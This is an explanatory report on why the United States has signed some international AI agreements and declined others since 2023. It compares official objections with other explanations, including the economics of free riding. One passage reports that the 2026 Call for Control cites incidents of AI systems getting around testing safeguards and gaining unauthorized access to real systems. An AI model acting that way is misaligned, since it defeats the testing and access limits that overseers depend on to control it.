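# United States Non-Participation in International AI Safety Agreements and the Comparison with Climate Treaties

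## Which international AI agreements has the United States joined, and which has it declined?

Since 2023, governments have negotiated international texts on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). The United States, where most of the leading AI developers have their headquarters, signed the early ones. Since February 2025, it has declined to sign a summit statement in Paris and voted against the appointment of a United Nations (UN) scientific panel. It is also not listed among the signatories of two texts from autumn 2026 that deal directly with the control of advanced models. However, since February 2025 it has also endorsed a declaration in New Delhi, stayed in a network of government testing institutes, and founded Pax Silica, a group of states that cooperate on AI supply chains.

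Many of these texts deal with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and answer chemistry questions, whereas a narrow system does one job, such as reading X-rays. Governments single out frontier models because they tend to be the first to show new abilities and any new dangers that come with them.

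### Declarations, treaties and the Senate

A declaration is a political statement by governments that creates no legal duty, though a government that signs one and then ignores it may lose some trust. A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding in international law. The main AI safety texts of the past three years include only one treaty, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention. The UN General Assembly can use resolutions to set up its own bodies and appoint people to them, but not to impose AI rules on member states.

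Governments usually join a treaty in two steps, signing and ratification. By signing, a government accepts the wording and signals that it intends to ratify. Until it decides whether to ratify, it should not act against the treaty's basic purpose. Ratification formally commits it to the treaty's obligations. A government can sign a treaty and leave it unratified for decades.

The president can sign a treaty alone, but under Article II of the Constitution can ratify it only with the consent of two thirds of the senators present. If all 100 senators vote, that means 67, more than either party has held since the 1960s, so a contested treaty needs votes from both parties. Presidents can also conclude executive agreements, which bind the country internationally without the two-thirds vote, but a later president can usually drop them. A declaration requires no vote in Congress, so the administration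 alone decides whether to join or decline one.

Non-participation can mean leaving a text unsigned, signing without ratifying, voting against a resolution, or withdrawing after joining. Press accounts tend to say a state "refused" in all of these cases, but the differences matter for the American record.

### Public goods and free riding

Much of the argument about American absence relies on two ideas from economics. A public good is a benefit that nobody can be excluded from and that one person's use does not use up. Free riding means enjoying the benefit of others' efforts without contributing. Suppose a lamp on a private lane with ten houses costs $1,000 a year to run, and each household would pay up to $150 a year for the light. If all ten share the bill, each pays $100. But a household that refuses to pay still gets the light and saves its $100. If three households refuse, the other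 seven owe about $143 each, which is still worth paying. If a fourth refuses, the share rises to about $167, more than the light is worth to any of them, so the lamp is turned off even though all ten households wanted it.

A state that stays out of an AI safety agreement is free riding in this sense only if the members' efforts protect that state too.

### How much of frontier AI is in the United States

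A country's absence from an AI agreement matters more if it hosts more of the world's AI activity. In July 2026, 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly published their first assessment, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026). It reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, and China had 15%. *AI explained* (Dickinson, 2026), a summary for the UN's news service, gives their combined share as roughly 90%.

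Developers train frontier models on clusters of this kind, so the shares are a fair first measure of where frontier development can happen. But the panel's figure covers only publicly known clusters and sorts them by location, so a Chinese or European company that rents machines in Texas adds to the American total. Output is also less concentrated than computing. For 2025, the panel counts 59 notable AI models from institutions in the United States (55%), 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else. Notable models are a broader class than frontier models, however, and private firms built 91% of those counted.

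The computing shares provide an estimate of an agreement's coverage, the share of frontier AI development under its rules. If every state except the United States joined an agreement and applied it to the machines on its own soil, the rules would cover about a quarter of computing capacity. If China also stayed out, they would cover a tenth. Both figures are upper limits, because no AI agreement so far has come close to universal membership.

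### The record in date order

The table covers the main texts and votes from the first AI safety summit to early December 2026, including three declarations that the United States sponsored. "Binding" means binding on states under international law.

| Date | Text or vote | Binding | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | No | Signed | Signed |
| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration and ministerial statement | No | Signed both | Signed neither |
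| Sept 2024 | Council of Europe AI convention | Yes, for states that ratify | Signed, not ratified | Not signed |
| Feb 2025 | Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | No | Declined | Signed |
| Aug 2025 | UN resolution creating a scientific panel and a dialogue | No | Did not ask for a vote | Joined consensus |
| Dec 2025 | Pax Silica Declaration | No | Founder | Outside |
| Feb 2026 | Declaration on military AI, A Coruña | No | Not signed | Not signed |
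| Feb 2026 | International AI Safety Report 2026 | No (expert report) | Nothing to sign | Nothing to sign |
| Feb 2026 | Vote on the members of the UN panel | No | Against | In favor |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi declaration | No | Signed | Signed |
| June 2026 | Pax Silica statement on AI opportunity | No | Signed | Outside |
| July 2026 | UN dialogue in Geneva | No (a meeting) | Took part at working level | Took part |
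| Sept 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | No | Not signed | Not signed |
| Nov 2026 | Paris Call for AI safety and security | No | Not signed | Not signed |
| Nov 2026 | San Francisco Declaration (Pax Silica) | No | Signed | Outside |

### 2023 and 2024

The United Kingdom hosted the first summit in the series at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. The signatories acknowledged that frontier AI could do serious and even catastrophic harm, and they agreed to study the risks together. MeriTalk, an outlet that covers government technology, describes the text as focused heavily on safety and equitable access. It is still the only declaration centered on frontier risks that both the United States and China have signed.

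A second summit followed in Seoul in May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement, agreeing to define thresholds at which a model's risks would count as severe unless its developer reduced them. The United States joined both. China attended the ministers' session but signed neither. A group of companies also made safety commitments at the summit.

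In September 2024 the United States signed the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU, had invited the United States and other non-members to help draft the text. Parties must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights and democratic processes. They have more freedom in how they handle private companies, and they may exempt national security. The convention takes effect once five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. The United States has not ratified it, so its signature only expresses a previous administration's intent. Even if ratified, the convention would do little about the risks that led governments to meet at Bletchley, because it focuses on rights rather than on testing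 powerful models.

### 2025

All of these signatures date from Joe Biden's presidency. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and three weeks later France and India hosted the next summit in Paris. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports that dozens of countries, including China, signed a statement in favor of AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" and sustainable for people and the planet. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. The British government complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. Refusing to sign in Paris did not reliably indicate hostility to safety rules, because the British government has since joined the Paris Call of November 2026, a much more specific text.

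The UN track began that August, when the General Assembly created both the scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly (2025) set the panel at 40 members, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation and no UN employees. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the resolution passed by consensus. The United States let it pass, though that same morning it asked for a recorded vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against.

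### February 2026

Six months later the United States changed course on the panel, in a month that also brought two summits and an expert report.

The summit on military AI came first, on February 5 in A Coruña, Spain. Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 signed the joint declaration and 50 did not, including the United States and China (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). The signatories committed to 20 non-binding principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment, robust testing, and personnel training. The United States had endorsed the earlier non-binding texts from The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, together with around 60 nations, so its decision not to sign in A Coruña was a change in position.

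In the same week, a group of scientists published the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which is often listed as an international AI agreement but is not one. The states at Bletchley mandated the report series. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated a representative to an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed and had full discretion over the content. Governments do not sign the report or take on duties through it, although they could use its evidence in an agreement.

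The Secretary-General recommended 40 people for the UN panel. Such appointments often pass without a vote, but the United States objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and requested a recorded vote in New York. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) reports that 117 states voted in favor, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the 193 members have no recorded position. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, as did Russia and China, according to an Associated Press report published by WTOP, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The American vote had little practical effect. The panel began its work with two American and two Chinese members, and all 40 serve in a personal capacity,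 not for their governments.

The United States signed the New Delhi declaration, which closed the AI Impact Summit later that month. The official list of endorsers, published by the AI Impact Summit (2026), has the United States as number 86 and China as number 15, out of 87 countries and two international organizations. MeriTalk also reported that the United States had signed. Common Dreams (2026), writing before the text came out, had expected the United States not to sign, and pointed to a speech at the summit in which a White House adviser rejected global governance of AI. Reported totals differ because the number of endorsers changed slightly in the following days. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) cites the Indian IT ministry for 88 endorsers on February 21 and 91 soon after.

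The United States signed the declaration, but the administration gave up very little by doing so. The content helps explain how 87 countries, including Iran, Russia, Ukraine and Israel, could agree on it. The declaration has seven headings, from access to computing resources to skills and energy efficiency, and the initiative under each is described as "voluntary". The endorsers mostly just "take note" of these initiatives or recognize them. On security, they recognize the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The text does not mention frontier models, testing before release, or loss of control.

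### The Geneva dialogue

The first session of the UN dialogue took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. States had no pledge to accept or refuse, so attendance is the only measure of a country's position. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first international AI forum to seat all 193 UN members alongside companies, academics and civil society. The United States had named both the dialogue and the panel in its February objection, but it still attended at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, gave a speech about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty.

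Safety was one of four themes in Geneva. In the consultations beforehand, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups ranked safety first. The dialogue will hold a second session in New York in May 2027 and has no mandate beyond that.

### The two texts of autumn 2026

Norway and Finland head the list of names under the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which its signatories released on September 21, 2026. They open with recent incidents in which AI systems got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to real systems. Three requests follow, each to a different audience:

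- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organizations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also see to it that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation.
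- UN member states should explore founding an international institution. It would write standards, make it possible to verify compliance, and call governments together once models pass certain levels of capability.

The institution is the boldest of these ideas, but the signatories propose only to "explore" it. They also ask for "mandatory" testing, which goes further than earlier summit texts, but they don't say who would require it.

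The official version of *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories. They are the President of the European Commission and leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, with two from Finland. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The Call remains open to other leaders, and a day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. The United States and China are not on the launch list, but neither are France, Japan and the United Kingdom, so absence from the list does not by itself amount to opposition.

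France, Japan and the United Kingdom did sign the next text, from a meeting in Paris on November 9. The Élysée calls it the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands calls it the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Press counts of the signatories vary, but the Dutch government lists nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia).

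The Paris signatories commit to setting up a common framework, with shared technical standards, for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository. The framework should focus especially on loss of control over a model and on misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

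The states recognize that their laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build fail-safe mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training or internal use. Their commitment on outside testing is weaker, because they will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". This condition leaves room for judgment, and the Call for Control does not include it.

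The signatories want rapid alerts about serious cyber incidents and about incidents in which people lose control of an AI system. Governments commit to confidential channels for whistleblowers. They agree only to explore whether a permanent mechanism for cooperation between states and companies would help.

The Paris Call sets no deadlines or risk thresholds, but its signatories set it apart. The American companies Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted commitments in Paris that their own government did not sign. Google and Meta did not sign either. The nine states that signed account for only a small part of the world's AI computing, since all countries outside the United States and China together have 10%. The companies give the Paris Call a much wider reach, but no government with authority over the American firms has undertaken to enforce their promises.

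### What Washington leads or stays in

Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, concerns the inputs to AI: critical minerals, energy, semiconductors, advanced manufacturing and data centers. The UN panel names three firms that each hold 80% or more of their world market: ASML in Europe for the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC in East Asia for leading-edge chip production, and NVIDIA in the United States for AI chip design. So although the United States has three quarters of the large clusters, it depends on other countries to make the chips for them.

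Signatories of the non-binding Pax Silica Declaration affirm a commitment to "mutual prosperity, technological progress, and economic security". *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the think tank ITIF, lists seven founders: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. India joined in February 2026 on the sidelines of the New Delhi summit, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), which describes the group as an effort to counter China in AI. Ten more joined at a second Pax Silica summit in Washington in June, including Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and Kazakhstan. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) confirms that the EU also joined as a body. By August the declaration had 25 signatories.

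The June summit also produced a separate statement, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, with 35 signatories including the United States. It is the closest the United States has come to offering an alternative to the safety declarations. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarizes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI.

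A third text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, followed in November. Its signatories aim to identify which technologies and supply chains behind AI need more protection, and to treat their security as a shared responsibility. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists ten signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* (Open Magazine, 2026) adds that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within days. In this declaration, "security" means protecting technology from theft, misuse and disruption, not testing what a model might do. Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese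 state newspaper, attacked the declaration as a political pact in *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

Pax Silica's practical effect is uncertain. Tanner and colleagues describe a first round of funding for three projects, at between $1 million and $50 million, and a pilot with Panama's ports and customs to speed shipments of chips and minerals. At a closed discussion in July, several participants asked what the group had to offer without a public roadmap, and said many signatories mainly wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models.

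China has been building its own organization. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. Participants in the July discussion said it had no Western members and few African ones, and judged it stronger on appearances than on commitments.

The United States has also stayed in one body that is plainly about safety, an international network of AI safety institutes. Several governments formed it in 2024 to link their new institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* lists continued American membership among the safety measures that the Trump administration has kept. The other members are eight countries and the EU, and China does not belong. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and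 Innovation in June 2025, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The work under the new names is close to what the Paris signatories want. Members of the network try to strengthen the science of testing AI models, and the Paris text singles out the network as a way to make test results comparable between countries. The United States therefore belongs to a technical body on which part of the Paris Call depends, although it has not joined the Call itself. The American center can contribute to this work through its agreements with AI developers. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, and it had reached earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024.

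The Group of Seven (G7), a group of large advanced economies that includes the United States, is a smaller exception. Its leaders adopted nine declarations at Évian, France, in June 2026. One, on children's safety online, includes commitments to build age-appropriate AI systems and to act together against AI-generated images of child abuse. The leaders did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's framework for developers to report how they manage risk, in their texts, although ministers had updated it the month before.

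### The pattern

The United States signed the Council of Europe convention, the only one of these agreements that can legally bind a state. Everything it has declined since 2025 was voluntary, so legal force does not distinguish the agreements it signed from those it declined.

The record sorts better by subject matter. The declarations that the United States has signed since January 2025 are mostly about growth, adoption and secure supply. Those it has stayed out of contain requests for outside testing, incident reporting or limits on military use, and its one vote against concerned a UN body. Two cases fit this pattern badly. The United States declined the 2025 Paris statement, although it was mild and committed its signatories to little. It also stayed in the testing network, which is about safety.

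China's record differs from that of the United States most clearly at the UN and in Paris in 2025, where China took part and the United States did not. Their records match on the texts with the most specific demands. Neither country signed in A Coruña, and neither is on the published lists for the Call for Control or the Paris Call. Together they have about 90% of the computing power in the largest clusters, and both are outside the two declarations written for frontier AI in 2026.

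Many American allies have signed texts from both sets. Australia, Singapore, Germany and the European Commission have signed both the Call for Control and the Pax Silica Declaration. Japan and the United Kingdom signed both the Paris Call and the San Francisco Declaration within about a week. The Netherlands has signed the Call for Control, the Paris Call and the Pax Silica Declaration.

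## Why does the United States decline?

American officials have set out their objections to international AI rules in speeches and documents since February 2025. Vice President JD Vance spoke at the Paris summit that month, and the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, addressed the UN Security Council in September 2025 and again a year later, and spoke at the New Delhi summit in between. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, presented the administration's alternative in June 2026. Trump himself addressed the subject at the UN General Assembly on September 22, 2026.

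These statements combine five claims: that regulation slows growth, that international bodies threaten national sovereignty, that China gains influence through these bodies, that the texts carry unrelated political aims, and that the risk is exaggerated. The claims are largely independent. For example, a government could believe AI is very dangerous and still distrust the UN.

### Growth

Vance told his Paris audience that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He argued that too much regulation could destroy a young industry, and that restrictions would mostly help the companies already in the lead. His main example was the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, under which small firms face heavy compliance costs or large fines and some companies have blocked European users. He also said that "hand-wringing about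 safety" would not win the future of AI (Washington Times, 2025). Supporters heard a defense of what the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* calls "permissionless innovation", which means that developers can launch products without first asking for approval.

Vance said the world needed "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI instead of strangling it, and that the United States did not want to go it alone. Helberg made a similar argument sixteen months later, when he presented the statement on AI opportunity at the second Pax Silica summit. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" rather than primarily through restriction.

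The European example applies poorly to the texts the United States has not joined. The GDPR covers almost every business that handles personal data, including very small ones, while the Call for Control and the Paris Call concern a few frontier developers with large budgets. Vance's argument is therefore stronger against broad AI laws than against safety tests for the most capable models.

### Sovereignty

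Kratsios gave the fullest version of the sovereignty argument at the Security Council on September 24, 2025. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, he rejected attempts by international bodies at "centralized control and global governance of AI". In the UN transcript, he put his trust in the "independence and sovereignty of nations" over "bureaucratic management". He also argued that broad regulation encourages centralization, which makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* welcomed the speech as notice that the UN would not dictate American AI policy.

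Kratsios rejected global governance again in New Delhi in February 2026, at the summit whose declaration his government signed. In September 2026, Trump told the General Assembly that proposals for international oversight were a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). A day later, Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, 2026, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*).

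Helberg uses the word sovereignty differently. He contrasts "digital sovereignty", in which a country tries to build and control every layer of its technology, with "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. He recommends that other countries pursue innovation sovereignty in partnership with fellow free-market economies. This suits the United States commercially, because a country that does not build every layer itself has to buy some, and American firms sell many of them.

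None of the texts the United States has declined would have given an international body power over an American company. The UN panel can only publish assessments. The institution that the Call for Control proposes to explore comes closest, since it would write standards and help verify compliance. The sovereignty claim is therefore mostly a prediction that voluntary texts could lead to binding rules. That could happen, but the same argument would apply to the Bletchley Declaration, which the United States signed in 2023 and which has not led to any binding rule.

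### Chinese influence

In *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House complains that many international bodies have promoted "burdensome regulations" and are increasingly subject to Chinese Communist Party influence, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The plan's official summary lists countering this influence among its policies. Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* points out that the plan's remedy is for the United States to participate more actively, because China may otherwise fill the gap.

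Chinese diplomats use UN meetings to press their case against American technology policy. Speaking just before Kratsios in September 2025, China's executive vice foreign minister called for the UN to have "a central role" in AI governance. He also opposed decoupling, broken supply chains and "high fences around a small yard", a phrase associated with American export controls. The administration therefore has some reason to worry about Chinese influence, but that worry is a better reason to attend, draft and vote than to stay away. It is also a weak objection to the Call for Control and the Paris Call, since China signed neither.

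### Unrelated aims

The Action Plan also complains that international bodies promote "cultural agendas that do not align with American values". Vance warned in Paris against ideological bias and censorship, and criticized the EU's Digital Services Act for its rules on removing online content. Kratsios told the Security Council that "ideological fixations" on social equity and "climate catastrophism" were obstacles to using AI well.

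This objection has a basis in the 2025 Paris statement, which called for AI that is inclusive and sustainable for the planet. It applies much less to the two texts of autumn 2026, which are mainly about testing, incident reports and human control. The United States did sign the New Delhi declaration, even though that declaration covers energy efficiency and access to computing resources. It apparently found such wording acceptable when every initiative was voluntary.

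### Exaggerated risk

Kratsios listed both "so-called existential risk" and climate catastrophism as fixations. Trump went further. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay calling for developers to slow the pace at which they make their models more capable. Roytburg reports that Trump responded on social media that month, calling the existential threat a "hoax" and saying that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president.

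Ten days after the essay, Trump himself compared AI warnings to climate warnings at the General Assembly, saying that the people who had warned about global warming "are now saying that AI is going to kill us all". His comparison concerns the credibility of the people giving the warnings. Whether AI and climate present governments with the same problem of cooperation is a separate question that does not depend on anyone's motives.

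The administration acknowledges some AI risks. The Action Plan includes evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, investment in biosecurity, and research on how to control AI systems. Kratsios also warned the Security Council that improper use of AI could weaken deterrence and strengthen political repression. Trump promised to watch AI closely through the Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The administration therefore disagrees with other governments about how large the risks are, especially the risk of losing control of a model, and about who should manage them.

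### The voluntary alternative

Executive Order 14409 sets out the federal alternative, in which the government works with developers that volunteer to cooperate and does not impose a general duty on all of them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation's testing agreements with five large developers are also voluntary.

The administration hopes that American technology will set the standard abroad by being widely used. Kratsios told the Security Council in 2025 that he wanted American AI to become the "global gold standard", and offered allies complete packages of American technology to build their own systems on. CSIS describes this as setting standards in practice by spreading American products instead of negotiating. A country that buys the package gets whatever safety testing the developer and the American government have done, and has no say in what they test for.

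In practice the government has not relied only on cooperation. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. Users in other countries lost access, though their governments had no part in the decision. Roytburg adds that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that the administration stalled the release of the company's Mythos model. The administration is evidently willing to restrain a frontier developer when it makes the decision itself.

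### Is it free riding?

Officials' stated reasons may not be their actual reasons. Four common explanations are free riding, fear of losing a race, a general objection to international bodies, and domestic politics. More than one could be true, and the record is too short to tell which are, but they imply different behavior.

A free rider would avoid burdensome commitments while hoping that everyone else accepted them. The US record so far fits this pattern. The United States has stayed out of the Call for Control and the Paris Call, which place the heaviest demands on frontier developers, and it signed the New Delhi declaration, which makes almost no demands.

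Much of the rest of the US record does not fit free riding. The 2025 Paris statement would have required very little of the United States, which declined to sign it anyway. The UN panel publishes research that any government can use for free, so a free rider would have let the appointments to the panel pass. The United States forced a vote on them and lost heavily. It has also stayed in the international testing network, where it contributes expertise that other members can use.

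American officials also discourage other countries from making the effort, whereas a free rider would want them to make it. Vance invited foreign governments to follow the American model of light regulation. In September 2026 Kratsios told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with new global governance, according to *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

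The United States also has little opportunity to free ride on other countries' restraint. Three quarters of the largest clusters are on its own soil, so restraint elsewhere would give it only limited protection. In the Action Plan, the White House accuses adversaries of "free-riding on our innovation and investment", but it means that they copy American technology, not that they benefit from American safety work.

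### Is it fear of losing a race?

The White House opens the Action Plan by saying that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. In such a race, each developer or state gains by being first and is tempted to spend less on safety to get there. If officials believe they are in such a race, one would expect them to refuse commitments that slow American developers but not Chinese ones, and to be more open to texts that bind both countries or strengthen the American side.

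The two texts of autumn 2026 fit well with the explanation that the United States declines because it is competing with China. China is outside both, so an American signature would have put political pressure on only one of the two leading AI countries. The A Coruña declaration on military AI fits too, since neither country signed it. So does Pax Silica, which the United States founded and enlarged to secure supplies for its own side. In September 2026, the United States also reached what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal with China on AI incidents. A worried competitor could accept a deal between the two countries alone, because neither gives something up while the other carries on.

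Competition with China explains the US refusal to sign the 2025 Paris statement least well, because China signed it and nothing in it would have slowed an American laboratory. The US vote against the UN panel is also hard to explain this way, because a panel of experts who publish assessments does not restrict anyone.

Trump's description of the race weakens the argument somewhat. He told the General Assembly that the United States was leading China "by a lot", according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). A country with a wide lead can do some testing and stay ahead, although it may also want to keep its margin. Three of the American companies in the race, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, accepted the Paris Call's commitments, so they presumably did not expect to lose their position by doing so.

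### Is it an objection to international bodies?

Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters in September 2026 that "We will never put international order above US interests" (Watkins, 2026, *International system 'broken' and US will continue to act alone, Rubio says*). If a dislike of international organizations explained the US record on AI agreements, the United States would oppose anything the UN ran, on any subject, and would prefer agreements that it leads or that involve only a few states.

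The February 2026 vote against the panel is the best evidence for this view, and the other explanations account for it least well. Pax Silica, a group of states that Washington chose, also fits. But the United States had let the resolution creating the same panel pass by consensus six months before the vote. It sent officials to the UN dialogue in Geneva in July, and it belongs to the testing network and the G7, neither of which it controls. The Paris Call also fits badly, because the United States has not signed it even though it creates no new organization.

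American policy toward the UN is similarly mixed. *The UN Isn't Declining. It's Decomposing* (Patrick and Zaritsky, 2026) describes an administration that supports some UN functions and lets others decline. *What Trump Said at the UN Was Important* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) concludes from Trump's speech that the United States did not seem ready to leave the organization. The record better fits a narrower objection, in which the administration tolerates international bodies that exchange information or test methods but resists any that might acquire authority over American developers. Its vote against the panel fits this explanation only if officials saw the panel as a step toward such authority, as Kratsios's warning about "drift" suggests some did.

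### Is it domestic politics?

The refusals started when the presidency passed from Biden to Trump, which suggests an explanation based on domestic politics. Domestic politics also accounts for the 2025 refusal in Paris better than the other explanations do. The Paris text was weak, but it used the language of inclusion and sustainability that the new administration was opposing at home.

The need for Senate approval does not explain the refusals, because a declaration does not require a Senate vote. A change of president does not fully explain them either, because the same administration accepted the creation of the UN panel before it opposed the panel's members, and it kept the federal testing institute in the international network.

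Industry influence, which some critics see behind American policy, does not fully explain it. Three leading AI companies signed the Paris Call in November 2026, but the US government did not. Two months earlier, OpenAI had asked for a global coalition on AI safety under American leadership (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). Trump, meanwhile, threatened AI companies with "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" and singled out Amodei.

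The industry is divided, however. Google and Meta also stayed out of the Paris Call. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, called the fears in Amodei's essay overblown, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the essay. Nvidia makes its money selling chips, so it gains from rapid growth in computing whichever laboratory leads. Industry interests may therefore matter a good deal without Washington simply doing what the frontier laboratories ask.

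No single motive explains every US refusal. Fear of losing the AI race accounts well for the rejection of the most demanding texts, domestic politics for the refusal to sign the mild statement in Paris, and a dislike of outside authority for the vote on the UN panel. Of the four explanations, free riding has the weakest evidence.

### Dissent in the United States

The day after Trump's speech, Altman and Amodei gave the Security Council nearly the opposite message at its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Altman argued that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He asked for international standards, quick and accurate incident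 reports, and secure channels through which companies and governments could share them.

Altman also rejected the idea that competition leaves companies no choice, telling the council that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. But ABC News noted that both companies had released new models in the week or so since their leaders called for a slower pace. These releases are a reason to read the speeches with some caution, though they are also consistent with Amodei's statement to the council that no one company can manage these risks.

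More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, dated July 28, 2026, before their chief executives went public. The signatories asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. They disagree with official policy on both the size of the risk and the need for other countries' help.

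There is opposition in Congress as well. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026). The bill would ban AI systems far beyond human ability and systems that show certain warning signs, and it would pause advanced development. Casar has since called for prioritizing a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Congress has passed neither. A domestic law of this kind would not make the United States a party to any international agreement, but it would cover most of the world's frontier development without needing other countries to agree.

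Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, calls the White House and its allies "lonely" in insisting that AI must accelerate without governments setting ground rules. This was a fair description of their position among the governments that spoke at the UN that week. It is less accurate as a description of who has signed AI safety agreements, because many governments have not signed particular texts, for reasons of their own.

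### Britain and China

The British government, under a Labour prime minister who had little in common with Trump, also declined to sign the 2025 Paris statement. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband later said at the Security Council that the chief executives' warnings were right, and promised to seek a single set of global safety standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Britain then signed the Paris Call, which was more specific than the 2025 statement.

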